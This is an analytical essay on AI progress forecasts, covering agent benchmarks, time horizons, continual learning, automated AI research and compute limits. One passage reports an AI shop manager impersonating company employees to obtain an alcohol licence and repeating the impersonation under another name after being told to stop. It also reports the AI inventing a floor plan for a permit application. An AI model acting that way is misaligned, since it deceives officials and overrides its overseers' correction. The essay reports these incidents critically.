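Records of real work avoid some of the problems with benchmarks. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks assigned by employees. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

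Naam calculates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes from Google's. He estimates that forecasts based on the ECI and METR's chart would give horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Differences in familiarity might explain a factor of ten, and the messiness of real work presumably explains the rest.

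OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check on the speed of progress. If we treat the two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and draw METR's kind of curve through them, the results are as follows:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, a little more slowly than METR's, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Two points are very little to base a curve on, especially for the 80% figures, which lie well outside the range of task lengths OpenAI reported. Employees may also have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved. But agents may be getting better at long tasks without getting much more dependable at short ones, which would explain how Naam can see a growing gap in the same data that OpenAI presents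 as rapid progress.

It would also mean that a task's length has become a worse predictor of whether an agent will succeed. An agent can fail a 20-minute task that depends on something only the team knows, but may easily complete a four-hour task if all the information is in the code.

### Tests closer to whole jobs

Several groups have tried to test AI systems on work that is longer or less tidy than METR's tasks. Wiblin reviewed five of these tests in July 2026. Companies have released stronger models since then, so the results may understate what the best systems can do now.

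| Test | What the AI has to do | Result by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, designed by people with at least 14 years' experience | Graders preferred a human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 | About $10,000, compared with $1,000 a year earlier and over $60,000 for a good human player, according to its creators |
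| AI Village | Carry out real projects, alone or with other models | $2,000 raised for charity, an event with 23 visitors and 98 newsletter subscribers |
| Andon Labs' café and shop | Manage real businesses in Stockholm and San Francisco | Both open, both losing money |
| AA-Briefcase | A month of work in fields such as product management, from thousands of messy files | The best model completed everything a task required about 3% of the time |

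GDPval gives the most favourable result. When OpenAI published it in September 2025, the best models beat the human experts about 40% of the time. People graded the original answers but AI graded the newer ones, and human graders might have been less generous. Less than a year earlier, the AI graders had preferred the human answers, so the models have clearly improved. However, the tasks are separate pieces of work with clear instructions, so the test doesn't show whether a model could keep the job the tasks came from.

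Vending-Bench 2 covers a whole but artificial business. The best strategy, a rather strange one, is to bargain suppliers down until the stock is almost free and then sell only high-margin goods such as family-sized bags of crisps. Some newer models earn less because their developers trained them to behave more ethically and they avoid the most ruthless tactics, so a lower score doesn't always mean a less capable model.

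In the AI Village, earlier models forgot what they were doing and lost track of their situation, so people had to step in. Newer models stay on task for longer but spend too much time planning.

Andon Labs went furthest by giving AI managers real premises, staff and bank accounts. In Stockholm, an AI called Mona manages two baristas through the messaging app Slack. It arranged the café's electricity and broadband and sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries. But it sometimes misses the deadline for ordering food. It bought 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them, and when fresh tomatoes kept going bad, it ordered tinned ones for the sandwiches. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.

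An AI called Luna runs the San Francisco shop, whose funds fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Luna handles daily operations reasonably well but does almost no long-term planning. It once ordered too many toilet seats for the bathroom and put the extras up for sale.

Most new cafés run by people also fail, so we can't tell from two unprofitable businesses how far AI is behind human managers. No human manager ran the same premises for comparison, so we don't know how much of the loss Mona caused. The businesses do show that an AI can keep a simple business open, which few people would have expected from the agents of 2024.

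METR added tests of judgement in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations that METR's researchers might use. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year ago every model was "clearly below the bar".

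### Which failures come from not learning

One way to sort these failures is by whether the same model would still have made the mistake with a complete memory of everything that had happened on the job.

Many of them look like failures of judgement or planning. When Mona applied for permission to put tables outside, it invented a floor plan of the café. A better memory wouldn't have helped, because Mona had no floor plan to remember and should have asked for one. Similarly, in Vending-Bench 2, Wiblin thinks any sensible human player would stop to work out how to make the most money. A person could do that on the first day. Scoring a philosophical argument doesn't require months of experience in a particular job either.

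Other failures look more like a lack of learning. Mona tends to order things irregularly, whereas most new managers would start ordering weekly after running out of coffee once or twice. But a calendar reminder might solve that problem without any change to the model.

Mona's application for an alcohol licence is harder to classify. Mona impersonated an employee of Andon Labs and, after being told to stop, tried again under another employee's name. It may have lost the correction. It may also have retained the correction but interpreted it too narrowly, as a rule about one person. That would be closer to Sutskever's complaint that models generalise badly, and storing more corrections would help little if the model interpreted them so narrowly. Or Mona may have put getting the licence ahead of following the rule.

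AA-Briefcase tests one of the substitutes for experience by giving the model files containing the background to a job, which it would otherwise have to acquire over months. The model fully completed only 3% of tasks, which counts against the idea that a model can learn a job by reading. However, a task counts as a failure if any part is missing, and a human newcomer might also struggle with thousands of files.

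In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. A lack of continual learning may not explain this, even though a colleague of several months would know what the user wanted. Mowshowitz says that people had thought this problem was over, and earlier models didn't learn on the job either. If those models understood their users better, the new model's failure must have another cause, perhaps how OpenAI trained it.

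Poor judgement and planning seem to explain more of the reported failures than missing memory does, which supports Karpathy's view that continual learning is one obstacle among several. But the tests are badly suited to finding the obstacle Patel has in mind, because a human manager would also make mistakes in the first two months, and the difference between someone who learns and someone who doesn't should become obvious later. Andon Labs could test whether a model learns on the job by keeping the same one in charge for a year and comparing its mistakes in the first and last months, ideally alongside a similar café with a human manager.

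### Whether the gap between clean and messy tasks is closing

AI is much better at clean tasks than at messy ones, and it is improving at both. Forecasters need to know where it is improving faster. If its performance on messy tasks is catching up, AI that can do whole jobs may arrive fairly soon after METR's trend reaches a month-long horizon. If its performance on them is falling further behind, AI could become superhuman at programming and mathematics but remain mediocre at running a shop for many years.

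Wiblin considers this one of the most important open questions in forecasting AI's effects, and he doesn't think existing tests can answer it. One difficulty is that the tests don't share a scale. Mythos Preview's time horizon is measured in hours, while Vending-Bench 2 is scored in dollars. The best vending-machine result grew about tenfold in a year, and a time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in the same time, but there is no reason to think that ten times the profit represents as much progress as ten times the task length. METR's researchers rated the AI-designed evaluations by category, and a move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" can't be converted into a doubling time.

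Even on a common scale, it can be unclear whether messy tasks are falling further behind clean ones. Suppose AI's horizon grows from four hours to 16 on clean tasks and from ten minutes to 40 on messy ones. The ratio between the two stays at 24, but the difference grows from less than four hours to more than 15. A forecaster who expects exponential progress should look at the ratio, because a constant ratio implies a constant delay. If horizons double every four months, messy work is about a year and a half behind. But an employer who needs a full day of messy work done now would still see very little progress.

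The tests also change as AI improves. GDPval switched from human graders to AI graders, and the AI Village has repeatedly changed its models and projects. METR has only a few judgement tasks. Messy work is expensive to test because people have to judge it, sometimes months later, and they may disagree. It is hard to train AI on for the same reasons. OpenAI's records from real work come closest to a consistent series, but they cover one company for less than a year. The rough curves above also lead to opposite conclusions at 50% and 80% success.

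A direct experiment would be to train a model further on mathematics and coding alone and measure how much it improved at messy work. Wiblin suspects that AI companies may have such results but says none has published them. If the improvement carried over strongly, present training methods might be enough to bring AI to human level at messy work too. If little of the improvement carried over, developers would have to find a way to train on each kind of messy work separately or build a model that could learn it on the job.

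## Whether automated AI research would shorten the delay

A model that learns on the job may arrive sooner if AI helps to invent it. Daniel Kokotajlo argued this in a June 2025 reply to Patel's essay, which Mowshowitz quotes in full. Kokotajlo agreed with most of the essay. He expected a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, by early 2028, and thought this roughly matched Patel's even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes by 2028. But Patel gave even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo thought AI would by then be speeding up AI research, so ideas that seemed four years away would arrive within months.

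He expected gradual progress rather than a single breakthrough. In *AI 2027*, the leading company fine-tunes its model weekly and later daily, on data that increasingly come from real work. This clumsy method starts in early 2027 and gives way to a more elegant one by mid-year.

His argument has three premises:

1. AI can automate coding without continual learning.
2. Automated coding, followed by automated research, makes AI progress much faster.
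3. Continual learning benefits from the faster progress, so a solution follows soon after.

Events have supported the claim about coding. Models with fixed weights already do large programming projects. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt expected the models' 50% time horizon to reach years or even decades by the end of 2026 on coding tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. But he put the chance of fully automating AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Although that was almost double his earlier estimate, it implies that a company could have excellent AI programmers and still need human researchers for years.

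### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project's model describes how automated coding could lead to automated research. It works as a loop:

1. AI agents add to the work of human engineers, so a company can build and run experiments faster.
2. AI also improves at "research taste", the ability to choose experiments worth running.
3. Better experiments produce more efficient software. Together with more chips, this allows the company to train a more capable model.
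4. The new model is better at both coding and research taste, so the next round goes faster.

Since August 2026 the model has also allowed for the time a company needs to train a new system before it benefits from better software. This makes very sudden progress less likely in the model's forecasts.

The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, but it was unclear how long a horizon such a system would need. Lifland and colleagues now give most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. In August, Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the uplift from an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months. On these estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2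 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes when each assumption is varied separately.

| Assumption | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder requires an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of only 1.04 | Spring 2030 |

The faster doubling time comes from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier one is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the later one is a geometric mean. METR (2026) had criticised another of Anthropic's staff surveys for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own measurements ranged from 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought these measurements were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely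 to take part.

Three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue, gave the group similar dates in August. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result, though the group admits it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted its existing views. Lifland sets his own forecast later than the model's to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. Brendan Halstead, another forecaster, put the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 at 60%, compared with the model's 70%.

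The group's median dates moved earlier in April and August, and by much more in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. Together, METR's figures imply that AI alone had raised the pace of progress there to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulated futures in which AI had already increased the pace that much. Half of these reached a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the group also required the pace in May to have been only 1.2 times the old rate, the median date moved later, because that history implies slower growth than most of the remaining simulations showed.

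The group doesn't yet know why its model gave this acceleration such a low probability. Selecting the simulations that match METR's estimate doesn't fix whatever was wrong with the model, so the February date deserves little weight. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027.

### Whether research requires learning on the job

Patel doubted in 2025 that AI could invent an ability it lacked. If a good researcher has to learn on the job, AI can't take over research until it has continual learning, which would make Kokotajlo's argument circular.

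Researchers who have spent a year training models at one company have learned which ideas failed and which promising results turned out to be bugs. But a model that can't retain what it learns on the job is still better suited to AI research than to accountancy. Most of the research is code and text, the company can record every experiment, and small experiments often produce a score within hours, so a model can practise on them.

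A developer can also update its own model more easily than a customer can. It owns the weights and the records of its staff's work, and it needs only one internal version. It could retrain that version on its research every week, as in *AI 2027*. This would be a crude form of continual learning, limited to AI research, but that is the job that matters for Kokotajlo's argument.

The evidence about research taste is mixed. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts, according to Halstead's comments in the August update. But the tasks had checkable answers, so they probably missed choices whose value becomes clear only after months. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic,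 accepts METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

But AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. Anthropic's staff mainly use it as an assistant, and people can supply the memory it lacks. The charge of circularity is therefore weak against predictions of a moderate acceleration. It is stronger against predictions of complete automation, but Greenblatt still expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people's sample efficiency. He thinks companies will make up for inefficient learning with huge amounts of practice and computing power.

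### Scarce computing power and harder ideas

Suppose coding takes 40% of the time in a research project and AI makes it instantaneous. The other 60% takes as long as before, so a ten-week project takes six weeks. Faster coding can therefore speed up research by a factor of at most 1 / (1 − 0.4), or 1.67. If AI instead makes coding ten times faster, the factor is already 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or 1.56, so speeding up coding further would add little.

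Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument about Anthropic. When code takes little effort to produce, people can test more ideas, but they don't find good ones much more often. If half of the original work was not coding, and more code cannot replace it, even instantaneous coding can at most double the company's useful output. Kwa says that his assumptions are his own and that some of his colleagues disagree with them.

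The limit is less strict if code can replace some of the thinking. A researcher who can get code without effort might try five versions of an idea instead of taking a week to decide which is best. But Wiblin points out that coding is a shrinking part of what staff at AI companies do, and that AI may take many years longer to master the messier parts of their work.

Trying five versions also requires five times the computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work for overall AI progress to double:

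1. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better software. Faster researchers improve only the software. If each source normally provides half of the progress, software has to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
2. Better software requires both research labour and experiments. In her simple model, the two matter equally and the pace is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). With the same chips, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
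3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's guess is that they now need to be about ten times as fast as they would be without AI.

She means that researchers would do everything ten times faster, as if ten days passed in the office for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less.

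By the same formulas, automated coding alone speeds up progress only slightly. If it makes research labour 1.67 times as productive, software improves √1.67, or about 1.29, times as fast. If software provides half of all progress, AI as a whole advances only about 15% faster. To fit the progress expected between the start of 2028 and the middle of 2032 into one year, software would have to improve 4.5 times as fast. That would take about 20 times as much labour, even before allowing for new ideas getting harder to find. Kokotajlo's date therefore depends on AI speeding up all of research, not just coding.

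The equal weights are an assumption. If a 1% increase in labour raised the pace by 0.3% instead of 0.5%, tripling the pace with the same chips would take 39 times as much labour. More chips for experiments would help, but companies also need chips to train models and serve customers.

### Evidence from inside the companies

METR's estimate for Anthropic is much larger than automated coding alone could explain under these assumptions. Either AI already helps with much more than coding, or one of the estimates is wrong.

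Anthropic reported in September that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the company's automation levels and got a date of late 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the tasks Claude leads may not matter much to progress.

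Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on research is a plausible cause. In a document for its stock-market listing, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also found it plausible that the company's July models were past its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

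Estimates of the acceleration rose over the autumn. The technical report for Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more in September, and the one for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached 1.9 because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but its estimate depends on the method of analysis and the models included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Factors other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find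 that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the acceleration.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports another of METR's caveats, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

Anthropic's employees reported in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is close to Cotra's estimate of ten, but METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought, and because being faster at one's own work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR also saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

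McCandlish argues that the redactions in METR's report are justified partly because the details could help other companies speed up too. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders still can't tell whether AI is contributing important research ideas or mostly saving time on programming.

OpenAI's evidence is less dramatic. In September the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. OpenAI's later figures showed only a small increase in its overall pace, which is consistent with a tool that saves time but doesn't solve the problems that slow research down.

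Google's co-founder Sergey Brin made a similar claim in October, when he said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The blogger therandomarchivist reports the remark in *2027*, and also says that OpenAI has classified its Astra 6.2 model as having "High" self-improvement capabilities. Neither is a measure of how much faster research is going.

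### How soon continual learning would follow

We can estimate what these figures would mean for continual learning. Suppose that at the old pace it would arrive in five and a half years, in mid-2032, as Patel once expected. Suppose also that it depends entirely on better software, that software normally provides half of all AI progress, and that the new pace stays constant.

| Overall pace of AI progress | Pace of software progress | Continual learning arrives |
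|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the old pace (lowest METR analysis) | 1.2 times | Mid-2031 |
| 1.4 times (other companies' models included) | 1.8 times | Around the start of 2030 |
| 1.9 times (METR's estimate for Anthropic) | 2.8 times | Late 2028 |
| 2.9 times (highest METR analysis) | 4.8 times | Early 2028 |

METR's main estimate leads to almost exactly the date Kokotajlo gave in 2025. If the acceleration keeps growing, the date could be earlier. But the table assumes that research on continual learning speeds up as much as research on everything else, and there are reasons to doubt this.

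Some experiments take a long time however many researchers a company has. Testing whether a model gets better at a job over six months eventually requires letting it work for six months. Simulated jobs would be quicker, but the company would still need evidence that success in them carries over to real ones. In a quarter of his simulations, Halstead allows for unknown delays of this sort by requiring at least six months between the automated coder and AI at the level of top experts.

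Companies may also take a long time to choose the right idea. Patel noted in 2025 that two years had passed between GPT-4 and OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though the training method looks simple in hindsight. Mowshowitz replied that most of that time went into having the idea and committing to it, and that building the model took only about four months. Automated researchers could propose and test ideas faster, but managers would still decide which ideas got the chips. Greenblatt suspects that companies have neglected complicated forms of learning on the job because easier improvements were available elsewhere. If faster research produces more easy improvements, continual learning could remain a low priority.

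The past year also gives some reason to doubt that automated AI research would shorten the delay. If Anthropic made two years of progress between October 2025 and October 2026, and continual learning sped up as much as everything else, we might expect a released model to show some sign of this by now, but none appears to. However, The Indian Express reports that AI's share of the acceleration grew over the year, so most of the effect may be still to come.

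The AI Futures Project's newest forecast is that AI could well outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Such an AI would have to learn a new client's habits as well as an experienced accountant does, or do the job equally well without learning them. The forecast therefore implies a substantial chance that researchers will overcome Patel's obstacle within the next 13 months.

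## What a delay in continual learning would change

Researchers may need much longer than that. But a four-year delay in continual learning wouldn't necessarily delay AGI by four years. The delay would make no difference if AGI doesn't need continual learning, and it might make little difference if another obstacle took even longer to overcome.

### How much later AGI would arrive

We can calculate the effect of a delay using an invented example. Suppose developers solve continual learning in 2028, 2032 or 2040, and overcome all the other obstacles to AGI in 2028, 2031 or 2036. The three dates in each set are equally likely, and knowing one date would not change the odds for the other.

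If AGI doesn't need continual learning, it arrives as soon as the other obstacles are gone, and the median is 2031. If it does need continual learning, it arrives at the later of the two dates. There are nine equally likely combinations:

| Other obstacles fall in | Continual learning in 2028 | Continual learning in 2032 | Continual learning in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2040 |
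| 2031 | AGI in 2031 | AGI in 2032 | AGI in 2040 |
| 2036 | AGI in 2036 | AGI in 2036 | AGI in 2040 |

Four of the nine combinations produce AGI by 2032 and six produce it by 2036, so the median is 2036. For someone who gives even odds that continual learning is necessary, the chance of AGI by 2031 is 4/9, the average of the two cases (6/9 and 2/9). The chance by 2032 is 5/9, so the median is 2032.

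Now let continual learning slip by four years, to 2032, 2036 or 2044.

| Case | Median | Chance by 2028 | Chance by 2032 | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary, with or without the slip | 2031 | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Necessary | 2036 | 11% | 44% | 67% |
| Necessary, after the slip | 2036 | 0% | 22% | 67% |
| Even odds | 2032 | 22% | 56% | 83% |
| Even odds, after the slip | 2036 | 17% | 44% | 83% |

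If continual learning is necessary for AGI, the slip halves the chance of AGI by 2032, from 4/9 to 2/9, but leaves the median at 2036. At even odds that it is necessary, the chance of AGI by 2032 falls much less, but the median moves four years later. Medians can be erratic like this when there are only a few possible dates, so the average delay is a better guide. If continual learning is necessary, the slip delays AGI by four years in six of the nine combinations, by one year in another, and not at all in the other two. The average delay is 2.8 years, or 1.4 years at even odds.

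The two dates are probably not independent. More chips and better automated research would make both earlier, while a recession or a war over Taiwan would make both later. In the extreme case, the dates are both early, both in the middle or both late, so AGI that needs continual learning arrives in 2028, 2032 or 2040. The median is then 2032 instead of 2036, and a four-year delay in continual learning moves it by the full four years.

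Research teams at the same company compete for chips, so solving one problem early could also delay the other. If an early solution to one always meant a late solution to the other, AGI would arrive in 2032, 2036 or 2040. But models may retain too little from experience and misjudge clients for the same reason, such as the poor generalisation that worries Sutskever. In that case, one discovery might fix both problems.

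The effect of a delay also depends on its cause. If continual learning is late because one promising method failed, the other obstacles can still be overcome on time, but a slowdown across all AI research would probably delay them as well.

### Why a long delay could lengthen itself

So far this section has assumed that a delay in continual learning would push AGI back by a fixed number of years. If the delay lasted beyond about 2028 to 2032, it could push AGI back further, because AI has improved partly through increases in computing power, electricity and spending that can't continue at the present rate.

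Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The supply of chips is growing more slowly. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If both rates continued, the share of the world's AI chips needed for the largest training run would double every year. A share of 1% today would reach 100% in less than seven years.

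Electricity sets a similar limit. AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, roughly twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. Even if total demand doubled only once a year, it would reach 640 gigawatts by the start of 2032, about 128 times as much as New York City needs. Wiblin suggests that by about then the next big model might cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors would have to decide whether to pay for it without knowing if it would work.

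Slower growth in computing power could delay continual learning by years. Suppose a company has a good idea for continual learning but needs 25 times its present computing power to make it work. If its computing power grows fivefold each year, it waits two years. If its budget stops growing, its computing power can grow only as prices fall. The price of computing power has fallen by about 30% a year over the past decade. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about 1.4 times as much each year as the year before, and the company waits nine years.

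Patel reached a similar conclusion in June 2025. He thought progress after 2030 would have to come mostly from better algorithms, and that researchers would have used up the easier ideas by then. He therefore expected the chance of AGI arriving in any given year to fall sharply. If AGI hadn't arrived by 2030, he thought the world might look fairly normal well into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

Revenue may postpone the point at which a lack of money limits training runs. In July, Wiblin reported that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had grown at an annualised rate of 700% over the previous six months. He expected it to exceed $200 billion a year by the end of 2026. Anthropic's gross margin on running its models had risen from 38% to over 70% in a year, so it could pay for more of its research and training itself. Growth can't continue at this rate, because Anthropic's revenue alone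 would equal world GDP in early 2028. But even much slower growth would support larger training runs than investors might fund on trust.

AI companies can't spend their revenue on chips that haven't been made, though. The rent for an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, even though the world's available computing power was tripling every year. This suggests that chips were already scarcer than money. Wiblin adds that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Revenue can also pay for new factories and power stations, but these take years to build.

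There is no clear sign that the slowdown has begun. Epoch AI found some evidence that growth in chip sales had slowed further since 2024, but the change was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that the total computing power of the TPUs (Google's AI chips) that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Wiblin still expects a slowdown around 2030.

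A slowdown might even help continual learning. Companies that can no longer improve their models by making them larger have more reason to try ideas they neglected, and Scott Alexander expects them to do so. If the missing idea takes little compute to test, scarce chips won't delay it by much. A delay is most likely to prolong itself if the idea works only at a large scale, or if researchers need many compute-heavy experiments to find it.

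### Jobs and investment in the meantime

AI without continual learning could still change office work a great deal. Suppose each accountant at a firm spends 24 hours of a 40-hour week on work that anyone with the right documents could do, and 16 hours on work that depends on knowing her clients. If an AI takes over the first part and she spends four hours checking its output, her work takes 20 hours a week. The firm could then serve the same clients with half as many accountants, or keep all its accountants and serve twice as many clients. If it can't find more clients, it may lay off half its accountants, even though the AI can't do any accountant's whole job.

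Beginners would probably lose most, because they don't yet have the knowledge of clients and colleagues that the AI lacks. Employers already seem to be hiring fewer of them in the occupations most exposed to AI. If a delay lasted ten years, firms might run short of experienced accountants because they had hired too few beginners.

In December 2025, Patel predicted that by 2030 AI companies would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but wouldn't have automated all office work. If Wiblin's projection is right, they will reach that revenue about three years early, without much visible progress on continual learning. That would suggest AI can earn more as a tool than Patel assumed.

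A delay matters to investors, who have to decide whether to keep paying for data centres while they wait. Wiblin put the industry's capital spending in 2026 at about $600 billion, and estimated that the data centres would have to bring in about that much revenue every year to earn a good return. According to Patel, the world's knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If the total is $20 trillion, $600 billion is 3% of it, so tools that do a small part of office work could bring in enough revenue. Older chips have also stayed in use longer than many people expected, some for six to eight years, which gives their owners more time to recover the cost.

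But spending keeps rising, and AI companies might stop finding new customers once their tools have taken over the work that doesn't require learning on the job. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research group that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, describes a brief "AI winter" as possible if full automation of AI research takes until 2035. In that scenario, the value of AI companies would crash, and others might overtake today's leaders. A crash would also reduce research funding, which could lengthen the delay further.

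A delay would give governments and companies more time to prepare. By 2035 they would have had almost a decade of experience with AI at or above its present level, and people would have had eight more years than in a 2027 scenario to work out how to control more advanced systems. But during the delay, AI that helps scientists could also help someone make a biological weapon, and AI-written propaganda could make it harder for people to agree on what to do.

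Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30% to 50% more if companies fully automate AI research by 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a slower transition reduces the danger that a few people will seize power. But it also estimates that the future is worth 55% to 90% more if this happens by 2035 instead of 2045, mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence by 2045. These percentages depend on many judgements about politics and morality, and Forethought warns that its note is rough. The general idea that waiting could help for a while and then become harmful is more convincing than any of the numbers.

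### When continual learning arrives

When an accountant retires, her firm loses most of her experience, but copies of an AI model could share what they learn with each other. If 10,000 copies each worked as an accountant for a year and pooled what they learned, the model would gain as much experience as 250 people do in 40-year careers. In June 2025, Patel expected this to happen across the whole economy, with one AI in effect learning every job at once. He thought such a system might quickly become superintelligent even if nobody improved its algorithms.

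A calculation in Greenblatt's comment on the essay seems to support this. He estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10²³ basic calculations in a lifetime, and he expected AI companies to soon use about 10²⁷ in a single training run, enough for roughly 3,300 lifetimes. If a model learned as much from each experience as the best human learners do, using the same amount of computing power, companies would already have enough chips to make it vastly superhuman almost immediately.

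Greenblatt treats this partly as a reason to doubt that AI will learn so efficiently with so little computing power. He adds that progress might be slower if efficient learning requires a lot of computing power. If a machine needed 100 times as much computing power as a brain to learn the same thing, the same training run would cover only 33 lifetimes. If it needed 3,300 times as much, the run would cover one.

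More computing power also can't replace experience, since a faster chip doesn't make a client's financial year end sooner. Pooling gives a model many years of experience at once, but all from the same calendar year. A model that pooled the experience of 10,000 accountants who worked only during a boom might learn very little about recessions.

#### Why the change might be gradual

Patel himself expects continual learning to improve in stages, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. In his December 2025 essay, he also gives reasons the first company to make progress might not leave its rivals far behind. Once customers could use an early version, other companies would probably work out how it operated and copy it. People had expected earlier advantages, such as more users or more machine-generated training data, to compound, but competition between the leading companies had only become fiercer.

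He also expects pooling to bring diminishing returns. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot from their work, the next thousand would learn less, and the millionth might see almost nothing new. Suppose the error rate halves whenever the number of copies grows tenfold. Going from a thousand copies to a million would then cut the error rate to an eighth. A company with twice as many customers as its rival would make about a fifth fewer errors, which is a useful advantage but not a decisive one.

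Pooling could be difficult for technical reasons as well. Patel describes a suggestion by Beren Millidge that specialised agents might do different jobs and send what they learn back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. The central model would have to combine lessons from thousands of jobs without forgetting earlier ones, and researchers have been struggling with that problem since 1989. Clients might also refuse to let an accountancy AI share anything it learned from their records.

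Even gradual technical progress could have sudden effects on employment. Patel thinks AI with human-like learning would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. An employer satisfied with one copy could order more without the usual risk of hiring the wrong person. If a firm had kept five accountants only because its AI couldn't get to know the clients, it might soon stop needing them once the AI gained that ability.

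#### Whether a delay makes it more sudden

The number of available chips would limit how quickly AI workers could spread. The Decoder reported that the world had the equivalent of 15 million H100 chips in January 2026. If we assume that each AI worker needs one H100, that was enough for 15 million workers, with nothing left for training. If computing power kept tripling every year, there would be enough for about 1.2 billion workers after four years. If it grew more slowly, by about 40% a year, there would be enough for only about 60 million.

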